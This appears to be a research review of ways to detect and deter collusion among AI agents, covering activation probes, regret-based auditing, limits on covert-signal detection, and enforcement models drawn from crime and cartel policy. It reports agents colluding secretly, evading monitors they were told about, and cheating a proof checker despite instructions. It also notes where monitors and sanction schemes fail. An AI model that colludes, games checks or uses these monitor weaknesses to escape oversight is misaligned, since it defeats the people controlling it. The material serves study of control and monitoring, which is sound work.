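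The 1,900 comparison runs consist of 700 ordinary committees and 1,200 that look collusive in some way. In 600 of the 1,200, members have a private channel and use it honestly. In another 300, members receive the colluders' brief and invitation, along with a note that they have decided to refuse, and turn the others down in private. In the last 300, open pressure towards the target comes either from members who state a preference for it or from a public notice about costs.

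Part of the problem with the earlier scores is that NARCBench scores its committee discussions after the vote, when the outcome is already on record. At that point, flagging every committee in which someone voted for the option the colluders wanted gives an AUROC of 0.990 for detecting successful collusion. Before the vote, this rule finds nothing, and the AUROC of two language-model judges falls from 0.97 to 0.67. Catching colluders after a vote can still justify a sanction, but the rule requires the monitor to know which option they wanted, and it misses many failed attempts. NARCBench also excludes four scenarios in which the colluders didn't follow through, so its scores are weak evidence of how well detectors catch failed attempts.

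The comparison with agents that refused is more damaging. Mohsin and Rahman trained three kinds of probe that differ only in their training examples. The first follows NARCBench's recipe and learns from colluders and ordinary honest agents. The second also learns from the groups that look collusive. The third learns from agents that were given the brief to collude and told that going along was their own decision. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe that learns to tell them apart can't rely on the brief, because all of them received it.

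| | NARCBench's recipe | Look-alike groups added | Agents' own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| AUROC with the brief and private messages removed | – | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, at a 1% false-alarm rate | 6% | 86% | 19% to 45% |

NARCBench's recipe can't tell colluders from agents that refused. Adding the look-alike groups seems to solve this, but the probe could be detecting the refusal note. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman ran the same messages through the model again without the brief or the private conversation, and the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeat tests on code review and with two other models, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80. Removing the brief also gives the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on, which may explain part of the drop. The instruction therefore probably accounts for most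 of the signal, but not all.

These results weaken the case for using such detectors to decide on sanctions, because sanctions deter collusion only to the extent that joining makes a flag more likely. AcMAS, a detector by Xu and colleagues, flags agents whose activations have drifted from normal. When Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it, it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. At those rates, with a gain g of 100, the deterrence condition that accounts for wrongful sanctions, (p − f) × S > g, requires a sanction S of more than 3,300. If the detector never flagged refusers, about 114 would be enough. The 86% probe does better, but it still flags 59% of the runs in which the colluders received the brief and then did nothing, compared with 90% of those in which they acted.

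NARCBench varied names and instruction styles and gave some honest agents forceful personalities. As a check, a probe was trained on randomly split honest agents, and it scored no better than chance. Success on unfamiliar scenarios suggests that the probe hasn't just memorised a prompt. But none of these checks separates receiving an instruction from acting on it. For the blackjack game, a fairer comparison would include players that know the secret signals but refuse to use them.

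Mohsin and Rahman also question the comparison between probes and monitors that read text. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so a text monitor had little to detect. They labelled every member's public position in every round and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe's large lead over text monitors therefore comes mostly from information that isn't in the public record. Silent attempts were also less dangerous, since by the reported figures about 14% of them succeeded, compared with about 78% of the rest.

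### What remains when nobody gives an instruction

A probe that detects a secret instruction is still useful if the monitor can't see the instruction, for example after someone has hacked an agent. Agents could also acquire a collusive goal in training. Mohsin and Rahman simulated this by fine-tuning copies of the model on colluders' replies, with no secret instruction in any prompt. The 86% probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its usual threshold it flagged 21% to 28% of the runs without the hidden goal. The probe trained on agents' own choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the goal.

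The probe did much worse on published transcripts in which agents had colluded openly without being told to, scoring no better than chance. A simple classifier based on which words appeared scored 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion in the channel. The July incident looks more like these transcripts than like the committees, because nobody had briefed the agents to collude and they organised the attack in messages that investigators could later read. Searching agents' channels for obvious words may therefore be a better first defence against such cases than a probe.

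In the committee results, a monitor that used either the highest individual score or the combined evidence from all suspicious members caught between 82% and 95% of attempts for every coalition size from two to seven. A lone colluder was the hardest to catch. NARCBench's measure, the gap between the top two scores and the rest, worked best for pairs and failed for larger coalitions because it assumes that exactly two agents collude.

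These figures suggest that an extra colluder raises the chance of detection less than the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, predicts. If the monitor caught each member independently and caught 82% of pairs, it would catch 99.8% of coalitions of seven. In the experiment, it caught at most 95% at any coalition size. Members of a coalition had briefs with the same wording and discussed the same case, so a probe that misses one of them is more likely to miss the others. However, the experiment included few coalitions of seven, and all the agents were copies of one model.

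Detection also gets harder when agents know about the monitor. When Mohsin and Rahman told every agent that a monitor was reading its messages and internal state, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71% with the threshold unchanged. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Most of this loss came from scores falling overall, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it. They did not test agents trained to beat the probe, which could be harder to catch.

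### Comparing actions with the joint objective

Another way to look for collusion is to check who gains from the agents' actions. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with an explicit formula for the whole group's performance. In one task, six agents divide up software tickets. The group earns points for finished and urgent tickets, and loses points if an agent takes a ticket that doesn't suit it or if two agents take the same one.

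An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. Nakamura and colleagues define a coalition's advantage as the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If each outsider could have gained 6 points by switching and each colluder could have gained 2, the coalition's advantage is 4. Separately, a language-model judge rates the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

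Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel, without telling them to collude, and compared the results with runs that had no channel. Across 19 models, the judge's rating rose by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show an increase by chance, and the average increase was not statistically significant. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 models.

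A private channel therefore reliably changed what agents wrote but didn't reliably change what they gained. Some of the extra coordination may have been harmless. In one example, an agent suggests that it and its partner avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having another way to communicate. A longer test with GPT-4.1-mini found a significant gain for the pair, but the researchers had chosen that model because its gain was large in the earlier runs.

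This measure of advantage assumes that the auditor already knows who belongs to the coalition. An auditor could easily find the group of a given size with the largest advantage, since it consists of the agents with the lowest regret. But those would be the agents whose tasks suited them best, whether or not they had coordinated. The auditor would need other evidence to identify suspects, and could then use the advantage to measure what they gained.

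Agents can also collude without noticeably lowering the group's overall performance. In a hospital scheduling task, Nakamura and colleagues told colluders to benefit themselves without reducing overall performance. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually gained an advantage, while the group did about as well as an honest one. In a meeting scheduling task, several agents repeated a false claim about another agent's availability. Belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, but the group's overall result changed less. A monitor that checks only for a drop in overall performance may therefore miss a coalition, even as it grows.

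A monitor with access to the private channel worked well. In 40 paired runs of the ticket task, Nakamura and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to flag private coordination and report it on the public board, and the coalition's average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. That reduction is large, but its confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 6.1, and the monitor did not have to find the channel.

### Watching agents that belong to someone else

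Probes require access to a model's activations, and regret calculations require knowledge of what each agent could have earned. Both may be unavailable when agents work for different principals. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of a procurement platform where competing suppliers' agents submit bids. The operator can see the bids and their timing, but not the suppliers' models or private prompts, and it may see only some of the agents' messages and tool calls.

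Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) is an earlier detector that needs only the agents' visible behaviour. It uses mutual information to measure statistical dependence between agents over repeated runs. For example, if a supplier's choice of words regularly predicts who will win a contract, the words may be carrying a covert signal. According to Ghanem, *Audit the Whisper* adapts only within a fixed family of signalling methods, and its test environments had no tools. Mohsin and Rahman note that it also relies on the same group working together repeatedly, which may not happen in a large population where agents come and go.

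Ghanem derives a limit that applies to any detector restricted to visible behaviour. Let ε measure how far the colluders' record differs statistically from an innocent one. (It is their relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) If the monitor accepts a false-alarm rate of α, the share of colluding groups that it catches is at most

α + √(ε/2).

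With α at 1% and ε at 0.005, no detector can catch more than 6% of collusion. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, the limit falls to 3.5%, assuming that each message contributes separately to ε. If each round independently adds 0.005, ε reaches 0.5 after 100 rounds and the limit rises to 51%. To combine the rounds, the monitor has to recognise the same agents throughout, and Ghanem warns that a detector that starts afresh in each session will miss coordination spread over several sessions.

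Population-level monitoring covers a whole market or platform to try to make up for weak individual evidence. Who can do this depends on who governs the agents. A company that runs all of them can combine activations, messages and actions. The operator of a shared platform may see everyone's actions but need the principals' agreement to see anything else. Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments, the available controls shift from any single deploying organisation towards shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action. They also warn that oversight can become overloaded before humans can intervene.

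Even when every agent is monitored, detecting collusion requires knowing what honest behaviour looks like. Idowu and colleagues call telling coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge of monitoring AI agents, and note that new applications may have no record of normal competition to compare with. Current behaviour may already include collusion. Colluders can also add noise to their actions or keep changing their pattern.

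Ghanem suggests that principals could give a monitor limited, audited access to their models' activations. A simpler arrangement may be possible in markets where several competing companies' agents run on one developer's models, because the developer can read all the agents' activations, while the companies can't read one another's. The developer would need permission to use its customers' data this way, and some of them may profit from the collusion.

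### From eight agents to a thousand

| Detector | Evidence | Agents per group | Colluders | Work as agents are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probes | Activations | 4 | 2 | One score per agent, or one comparison per pair |
| Committee probes with look-alike groups | Activations | 3 to 8 | 1 to 7 | One score per message, then sorting |
| Regret and coalition advantage | Actions | 6 in the ticket task | 2, already known | One calculation for each option an agent has |
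| Ghanem's proposed detector | Messages, timing, tool calls | 4, 8 or 16, planned | Up to half, planned | At least in proportion to the number of agents |

Ghanem's paper still has placeholders in place of measured results, and its planned tests stop at 16 agents. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July, 150 times the largest committee that Mohsin and Rahman tested. The probes' computing requirements are unlikely to stop them from working at that scale. In the committee tests, a probe reads activations at three layers of the model for each message, and calculating a score from them takes very little computation compared with generating the message. The monitor can then find the most suspicious group of any given size by sorting the agents by score, without searching every possible group.

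Other methods start to need a lot of computation at smaller group sizes. Comparing activations between every pair of agents takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 agents. A language-model judge that rereads the whole discussion for each agent it rates would read 64 messages per round with eight agents, but a million with 1,000. Nakamura and colleagues measure the group's regret in some tasks by searching every combination of the agents' choices for the best joint result. If each agent has nine options, there are about 530,000 combinations for six agents and 3.5 billion for ten. Computing an individual agent's regret takes much less computation because it involves only that agent's own options.

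According to Ghanem's analysis, most of the proposed detector's computation grows in proportion to the number of agents and the length of their messages. The shuffling test is an exception because it repeats its calculation for each of K random shuffles of the agents' identities, and K shuffles can't establish a false-alarm probability below about 1/K. If the monitor tests every agent separately and accepts a 1% chance of any false alarm, the Bonferroni correction requires about 1,000 shuffles for 10 agents and 100,000 for 1,000 agents. Testing a hundred times as many agents therefore takes about 10,000 times as much computation, unless the monitor estimates the rarest results without simulating them.

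False alarms are a more immediate problem. Suppose 10,000 agents work in 1,250 separate groups of eight. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per group will flag about 12 honest groups each time all the groups complete a task. A rate of 0.1% would reduce this to about one. At that rate, Mohsin and Rahman's best probe still caught 70% of collusion attempts, but the probe trained on agents' own choices caught only 24%.

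If the agents form one large group instead, the threshold has to be higher. In the committee tests, where groups averaged about five agents, a 1% false-alarm rate per group means that each honest agent has roughly a 1 in 500 chance of being flagged. If agents' scores were independent, the same threshold would flag about 18% of honest groups of 100 and 86% of honest groups of 1,000. Restoring the 1% rate for groups of 1,000 would require raising the threshold from about 2.9 to 4.3 standard deviations, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. Agents that freely chose to collude scored 4.9 on average, so many of them would still exceed the higher threshold.

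Checking that threshold would take a lot of data on honest activity. Mohsin and Rahman used 1,900 comparison runs, so a 1% false-alarm rate meant 19 false alarms. The same number of runs with 1,000 agents each would involve 1.9 million agents. Data from smaller groups or other tasks may not be a good substitute. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe from committees to code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5%. Moving it from code review to committees produced 4%. They found that recalibrating a monitor requires honest activity from the new task but no examples of collusion.

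All these detectors also start with a known group of agents and test whether some of them are colluding. In a population of thousands, it may be unclear which agents are in contact. The attackers that Makins and colleagues tested got past per-agent monitors unless the defender knew which instances belonged together. A monitor for a large population therefore has to track which agents can communicate with each other before it can use any of these scores. In July, the agents communicated mainly through a channel that OpenAI hadn't set up.

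## Can a fixed inspection budget control a growing population?

Even with a good detector, someone has to investigate the flags and apply sanctions, and investigators are harder to add than agents. If the number of investigators stays fixed while the number of agents grows, each agent's risk of being sanctioned depends on how many others are breaking the rules and which agents the investigators decide to pursue.

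### Safety in numbers

The following illustrative model was built for this question, so its figures are calculations, not published results. In each period, a monitor can investigate up to ten agents. It can see which agents have broken the rules, but it must investigate an agent before sanctioning it. An agent gains 1 by violating the rules and loses 20 if the monitor investigates it. If more than ten agents violate the rules, the monitor picks ten of them at random.

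If everyone else complies, a lone violator faces certain investigation and loses 20 in order to gain 1. That is true in a population of any size, so general compliance is always stable. If everyone violates, each of the n agents has a 10/n chance of an investigation and an expected loss of 200/n. Once n exceeds 200, this loss is smaller than the gain, so nobody has a reason to stop, and general violation is stable too. The monitor can rule it out only if

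B × S > g × n,

where B is the number of investigations per period, S the sanction and g the gain. B times S therefore has to grow in proportion to the population.

| Population n | Share of violators at which violating starts to pay | Investigations needed at a sanction of 20 | Sanction needed with ten investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 500 | 1,000 |
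| 100,000 | 0.2% | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Compliance also becomes more fragile as the population grows, because 200 agents violating at once are enough to tip a population of any size out of compliance. That is 20% of a population of 1,000 but only 0.2% of a population of 100,000.

The crime-policy scholar Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, compares this to a school class. A teacher can give her full attention to one child who throws a spitball, but not to seven at once while two others are fighting. The same class with the same teacher can become orderly or disorderly because of an accident early on. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, conclude that a higher chance of punishment can reduce the amount of punishment, provided that offenders are sufficiently deterrable. In the illustrative model, if all 1,000 agents violate, the monitor imposes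 ten sanctions every period and the violations continue. If it credibly announced 51 investigations for a single period, agents would comply, it would sanction nobody, and it could then return to ten investigations per period.

Waiting until control is lost makes recovery expensive. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) gives an example with 1,000 firms, each of which must spend $20,000 to comply. The regulator can secure a fine of twice what it spends on prosecuting a firm. A budget of just over $10,000 keeps every firm compliant, because a lone offender would face a fine larger than its compliance cost, and the regulator never has to spend the money. Once all the firms violate, restoring compliance takes more than $10 million. That is larger than the budget for maintaining compliance by a factor equal to the number of firms, so losing control becomes more expensive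 as the population grows.

### Announcing whom to pursue first

Kleiman uses a two-player game to show how an enforcer can do without the larger budget. Al and Bob can each comply at a cost of $10 or risk a $15 penalty, and the enforcer can punish only one of them per round. If both violate, each has an even chance of punishment. The expected penalty is $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. If the enforcer instead announces that it will punish Al whenever both violate, Al is certain to lose $15 by violating, so he complies. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he complies too, and the enforcer punishes nobody. The same reasoning extends in theory to any number of players, since nobody wants to be the violator who is first in line for punishment.

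Kleiman and Kilmer's dynamic concentration applies this idea in stages. The enforcer focuses on a small group until its members comply, then uses the freed capacity to enlarge the group. Kleiman (2005) writes in *When Brute Force Fails* that enforcers can achieve in stages what they could not achieve all at once. In the illustrative model, the monitor could start by announcing that all ten investigations will go to violators among the first 199 agents. Even if all 199 violated, each would face a slightly greater than 5% chance of losing 20, so each does better to comply whatever the others do.

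The monitor can then add more agents, though accidental violations slow it down. If 1% of agents violate by accident, the first 199 produce about two violations, which leaves room for about 197 more agents. If the monitor keeps adding agents this way, ten investigations per period can get 10,000 agents to comply after about 70 periods. Getting them all to comply in a single period would take just over 500 investigations. The process stalls at about 20,000 agents, when accidents alone produce 200 violations. It also works only if agents already in the group expect one another to keep complying, because any group of more than 200 could return to widespread violation.

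Kleiman and Kilmer supported their argument with Monte Carlo simulations, which run a model many times with random draws. The programmer samil, in *Crime - punishment simulator*, quotes the set-up of a similar simulation from Kleiman's book. In that simulation, a probation officer can punish at most eight violators a week. Each probationer becomes more likely to violate after getting away with it and less likely after being punished. Because probationers learn from experience, they don't need to work out what everyone ahead of them in the queue will do.

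*Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons through Targeted Punishment* (Johnson, 2015) simulated 200 players, nearly all of them inclined to defect. Cooperators shared a limited capacity to punish. Players who all started out cooperating kept cooperating under almost every combination of punishment strength and player rationality. When they all started out defecting and cooperators punished every defector equally, cooperation took hold under far fewer combinations.

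Johnson then made the players answerable in turn. Under a "single file" rule, a defector risked punishment only if the player just ahead was cooperating. In about 12% of the combinations, players could still sustain cooperation but not reach it. That share fell to just over 3% when Johnson used groups of ten and made each group answerable once 80% of the group ahead cooperated. This may be because one player who keeps defecting can hold up everyone behind them in a single file, but not in groups. Both rules still worked fairly well after Johnson moved a quarter of the players to random places in the order and made their inclinations less predictable, so an enforcer doesn't need to know exactly who is most tempted.

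### How mistakes limit a queue

*Rule Enforcing Through Ordering* (Sychrovsky, Desai and Loebl, 2023) reports that well over 100,000 minor traffic offences lapse in Prague every year because officials don't process them in time. It proposes a public queue that puts the offenders who have paid least at the front, where they face prosecution. If nobody forgets to act, the only equilibrium is for everyone to pay the fine. But forgetful offenders near the front use up the capacity to prosecute, so those far enough back can safely ignore the fine.

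In the illustrative model with 1% accidental violations, their formula implies that a fixed order deters only about the first 1,570 agents. For agents further back, the chance that fewer than ten agents ahead have violated by accident is below 5%, so they can expect to gain by violating. Halving the accident rate roughly doubles the number of agents deterred. Sychrovsky and colleagues likewise suggest that an authority could advertise the scheme, which may be much cheaper than hiring more staff.

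A strict order can even undo compliance that already exists. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents violate by accident, the rest comply, and the monitor picks ten violators at random. Anyone who violates on purpose then has about a 10% chance of losing 20, which is enough to deter them. If the monitor instead follows a fixed order, roughly 8,400 agents at the back learn that they can violate safely.

Hernández, Neeman and Zultan (2023), in *Deterrence of Unwanted Behavior*, found a similar pattern in a laboratory. Participants chose between a safe payment of 5 units and a lottery that stood for a violation. The lottery paid a reward or, if the participant drew a sanction, imposed a loss. Sometimes a coloured signal marked rounds as high-risk or low-risk, while the average risk of a sanction stayed the same. Under uniform enforcement, 59% of choices were violations when the reward was 50 and the loss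 10, 33% when both were 30, and 12% when the reward was 10 and the loss 50. Concentrating the risk in some rounds reduced violations in the first case, made no difference in the second, and increased them in the third.

Hernández and colleagues also cite two policing experiments. Doubling patrols in Kansas City had almost no statistically significant effect on street crime, while doubling them in small hot spots in Minneapolis reduced total crime by 6% to 13%. Overall, the evidence favours concentrating enforcement where violations are common and spreading it more evenly once most agents comply.

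### When violators share their losses

An announced order works because the agent at the front bears its loss alone. A coalition can remove this deterrent by compensating the members who are caught. Suppose 400 agents violate together, gaining 400, and the monitor's ten investigations lead to sanctions totaling 200. If each member contributes 0.5 to a common fund, the fund can repay the ten in full and every member still keeps 0.5, whatever order the monitor follows. Violation is profitable for any coalition with more than 200 members, and deterring a coalition of k members requires B × S to exceed g × k. Deterring a coalition as large as the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would require either a sanction above 70 or more than 35 investigations.

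Sychrovsky and colleagues prove that such a group cannot be stable in their queue. If some members escape prosecution, the last one to leave the queue would do better to keep its money than to share the others' losses. If none escape, each would have done better to pay the fine. But the proof assumes that members are free to leave the group, so it doesn't cover a coalition that collects contributions in advance, or one company that runs all the agents and takes both the gains and the losses. Copies of a model that care only about the group's success wouldn't need compensation.

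The limit of 200 also assumes that each investigation leads to only one sanction. The limit disappears if catching one member exposes the whole coalition, as in the cloud model, or if auditing one copy reveals what the others did. Unlike a fine, permanent removal shrinks the coalition. But at ten removals per period, a coalition of 1,200 that can't replace its members would take 100 periods to shrink to 200.

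### Crime waves and maximum penalties

If the number of investigators is fixed, an authority can raise the sanction instead, as Becker's condition suggests. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, identify a problem when an authority can't add investigators at short notice. In their basic model, two agents each choose between no offence, a moderate one and a severe one. The authority sees noisy signals of what each agent did and can investigate only one, so it picks the one that looks worse. Bond and Hagerty call it a crime wave when agents settle on the most serious level of crime that can sustain itself.

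Another illustrative example shows why maximum penalties for moderate offences can prolong a crime wave. Suppose the maximum penalty is 20, a severe offence brings a gain of 10.5 and a moderate one brings 5.25. If both agents commit severe offences, each has an even chance of being investigated and comes out 0.5 ahead on average. An agent that switches to a moderate offence looks less suspicious, and its risk of investigation falls to, say, 32%. If the penalty for a moderate offence is also 20, the agent would lose 1.15 on average by switching, so it sticks to severe offences.

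If the authority cuts the penalty for moderate offences to 12, switching brings an expected gain of 1.41, so the severe offences stop. The two agents can't settle on moderate offences either, because each would again have an even chance of being investigated and would lose 0.75 on average. The lighter penalty for moderate offences therefore leads both agents to comply.

Bond and Hagerty prove that some reduction in the penalty for lesser offenses always helps in a crime wave. When crime is low, such a reduction often does harm because it tempts agents that would otherwise comply, so maximum penalties are often best. Posting on an unapproved message board is a lesser offense than joining an attack. If a monitor permanently shuts down agents for posting, an agent that has already posted has nothing more to lose by joining an attack.

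Bond and Hagerty's main results also hold for N agents and one investigation. With maximum penalties, a crime wave can sustain itself once the gain from a severe offence exceeds the maximum penalty divided by N. This matches the rule in the illustrative model with B = 1. More accurate signals don't change this threshold, because they can't distinguish between agents that are all committing the same offence. When crime is low, better signals reduce it, whereas adding investigators can increase severe crime. More investigators can raise the chance of being investigated for a moderate offence by more than the chance for a severe one, which was already high, so some agents switch from moderate to severe offences. Bond and Hagerty conclude that money is often better spent on information about whom to investigate than on more investigations.

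Fixed capacity is a better assumption for human staff than for software. METR's inquiry used roughly $300 in computing credits per transcript. At that rate, 500 investigations would cost about $150,000, and an operator could start them all at once. But people still have to decide what to do with the results, so adding automated investigators alone wouldn't have stopped the run that OpenAI's staff let continue in June.

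### Warnings before sanctions

Regulators often let violators off if they fix the problem after a warning, as the Norwegian Pollution Control Authority does. Nyborg and Telle show that this can protect a regulator with a limited budget, even though it seems to invite violations. In their example without warnings, the regulator has $100,000 for prosecutions, and the fine falls below the cost of complying once more than ten of the 1,000 firms violate. Each firm that intends to comply fails by accident 0.8% of the time, so about eight firms violate in a typical period. In each period, there is an 18% chance that more than ten do, after which all the firms stop complying. Over 15 periods, the regulator has a more than 95% chance of losing control.

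If the regulator warns firms first, it has to prosecute only those that fail twice, which happens 0.0064% of the time. The chance of losing control in any period falls to about 1.7 × 10⁻²¹. Warnings also allow the population to grow much larger on the same budget. Without them, accidents alone would require an average of ten prosecutions per period once there were 1,250 firms. With them, it would take about 156,000 firms to reach that average.

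The probability is that small only if firms make their mistakes independently. Copies of one model may all misread the same instruction, and the warning too. If this happened in one period out of 100, the regulator would lose control about that often, however many warnings it sent.

The model also assumes that the regulator inspects every firm in every period. Complying from the start is then cheaper than waiting for a warning, because a firm that waits has to pay extra to prove that it has put things right. But if this proof adds 10% to the cost of complying, waiting becomes cheaper once the chance of an inspection drops below about 91%. Warnings therefore suit visible slips, such as posting in the wrong channel. For covert collusion, which monitors catch much less reliably, warnings would mean that the first offence carried no penalty.

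### Random, risk-based and announced inspection

So far, the monitor in the illustrative model could see every violation. This is realistic for spitballs and failed drug tests, but covert collusion is hidden by definition. The next table therefore adds a monitor with no information and one with the detector from the base-rate example, which flags 90% of violators and 1% of innocent agents. All figures assume ten investigations, a gain of 1, a sanction of 20 and 1% accidental violations.

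| How the monitor chooses | What it has to know | Agents it can keep compliant | Can it end general violation among more than 200 agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all agents | Nothing | 200 | No |
| At random from flagged agents | The detector's flags | About 9,500 | No |
| At random from all violators | Every violation | About 20,000 | No |
| In a fixed, announced order | Every violation | About the first 1,570 | Yes, among those |
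| From flagged agents in a group that grows in stages | The detector's flags | About 9,500 | Yes, over many periods |

Purely random inspection gives violators no protection when others also violate, because each agent's risk is 10/n whatever the others do. But that risk is too low to deter anyone once there are more than 200 agents. Without accidental violations, risk-based inspection could keep 90 times as many agents compliant, or 18,000, because a violator is 90 times as likely as an innocent agent to raise a flag. If everyone violates, however, the flags no longer help, since nearly all the agents have one.

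Enlarging a focus group in stages solves that problem even with an imperfect detector, but it leaves the other agents unwatched while the group grows. In the first period, about 9,800 of 10,000 agents know they can violate safely, and a coalition can recruit among them. The monitor also has to tell agents they are being watched, because a threat deters only agents who know about it. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about their monitor, it caught fewer attempts, so an announcement should name the agents in the focus group without describing the detector.

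A monitor that investigates only flagged agents will never learn about collusion that its detector misses. It could use one of its ten investigations on a randomly chosen agent. It would need to keep the results private, because public audits like those in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model can help a cartel discipline its members. One random investigation per period would soon reveal a violation that 5% of agents commit, but finding any of five colluders among 10,000 agents would take 2,000 periods on average.

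## Will agents report one another?

Random inspections would take a long time to find one of five colluders among 10,000 agents, but each of the five already knows about the others. If each member independently reports the coalition with a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for a coalition of five and 64% for a coalition of fifty. This assumes that the probability stays at 2% as the coalition grows, but it may well fall, because a member that expects another to report has less reason to do so.

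### Waiting for someone else

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which a group needs just one volunteer. Everyone loses if nobody volunteers, but each player would rather leave it to another. Suppose every witness gains 100 if a coalition is stopped, and loses 20 by reporting it. A witness that reports ends up with 80, while one that stays silent gets 100 if anyone else reports and nothing otherwise.

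If the witnesses all behave alike and can't see what the others do, they settle where the two choices are worth the same, which requires a 20% chance that none of the others reports. With two witnesses, each therefore stays silent 20% of the time, and both do so 4% of the time. With more witnesses, each one can stay silent more often. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) writes U for the benefit and K for the volunteer's cost. In that notation, the chance that none of w witnesses reports is

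(K/U)^(w/(w − 1)).

| Witnesses | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody reports | Chance that nobody reports if the first reporter earns 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 0% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% | 0.5% |

As the number of witnesses grows further, the third column approaches K/U, or 20%. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that the chance of nobody acting still rises with group size when only one of the volunteers has to do the job, so letting one willing agent report for the rest doesn't remove the problem.

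The last column of the table is an illustrative calculation in which every reporter still loses 20 and each is equally likely to be first and collect the reward. With up to five witnesses, reporting is now worthwhile even if all the others report too. With fifty, about five report on average, compared with 1.6 without the reward, and it becomes very unlikely that nobody reports. However, the monitor then has to read about five reports on the same coalition, and most of the reporters receive no reward.

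People do better than the theory predicts when there is no reward. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups but typically don't find that larger groups are less likely to produce a volunteer. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, suggests this may be because some people dislike not knowing the odds. In that model, large groups contain some members who always volunteer and others who never do, and the chance that someone volunteers eventually reaches 100% as the group grows.

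Differences between members also help, as Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) argue in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*. If one agent clearly has the least to lose by reporting, the others have no reason to wait for each other. An operator can create this difference by assigning some agents to report. Idowu and colleagues suggest agents that earn a bounty for verified reports about their peers, and "shadow" agents that watch messages or prices without taking part. If 5% of agents had this job and a coalition recruited at random, the chance of including at least one would be 23% for a group of five and 92% for a group of fifty. In practice, colluders would try to screen their recruits.

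### A hundred agents and an unread complaints channel

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's experiment of September 2026, in which agents reported one another without a reward. All hundred agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they had 71 problems to solve. They could use the message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions were not to cheat. Once the automatic checker had accepted a proof, the problem was closed to everyone else.

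The agents had solved 37 problems when one of them found a weakness in the checker. Accepted submissions went straight into the library, where other agents could study them, and some agents also shared the method in private messages. Within about 27 minutes, cheating agents had claimed all 34 remaining problems.

Nine of the hundred agents cheated outright, and another five did so after first refusing. Twenty-four reported the cheating, and 62 never noticed it. One of the five who changed course reasoned that the threat of rejection now looked like a bluff, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Honest agents were also running out of problems to solve, so each fraudulent proof put them further behind.

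Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 24 (63%) opposed it. They checked proofs, filed complaints, warned others and proposed repairs to the checker, and some stopped working in protest. With the costs and benefits in the table, the volunteer's dilemma predicts only one or two reporters in a group this size, so these agents evidently weren't all waiting for someone else. The comparison is loose because the 24 whistleblowers include agents that joined a boycott or warned their peers, as well as those that complained to the organisers.

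Their opposition didn't change the outcome. Kumari explains that whistleblowers couldn't remove a fraudulent proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. Their complaints went to a channel that the researchers read only after the run. Even a monitor that checked this channel once an hour could have seen the complaints after the last problem was gone. The Indian Express reports that the researchers recommend giving groups of agents graduated sanctions and a say in their own rules.

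A single run is enough to show that agents can start reporting on their own, but not how often they will. The Next Web adds that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke unlikely, but all the agents ran on the same model under similar instructions, so a hundred agents don't amount to a hundred independent observations. Replacing the 2% in the opening calculation with 24% would also be a mistake, because the whistleblowers were competitors who lost problems to the cheats, whereas a member of a coalition gives up its own share of the gain by reporting. The cheating was also visible in a library that everyone could read, which a covert coalition would avoid.

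### The race to confess

Competition authorities use leniency to give colluders a reason to confess first. The United States guarantees amnesty from criminal prosecution to the first firm that confesses. In Europe, MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel of truck manufacturers to which it belonged, while the other members that cooperated got reductions based on how early and how fully they did so. Idowu and colleagues recommend that agents likewise receive larger benefits for earlier disclosures.

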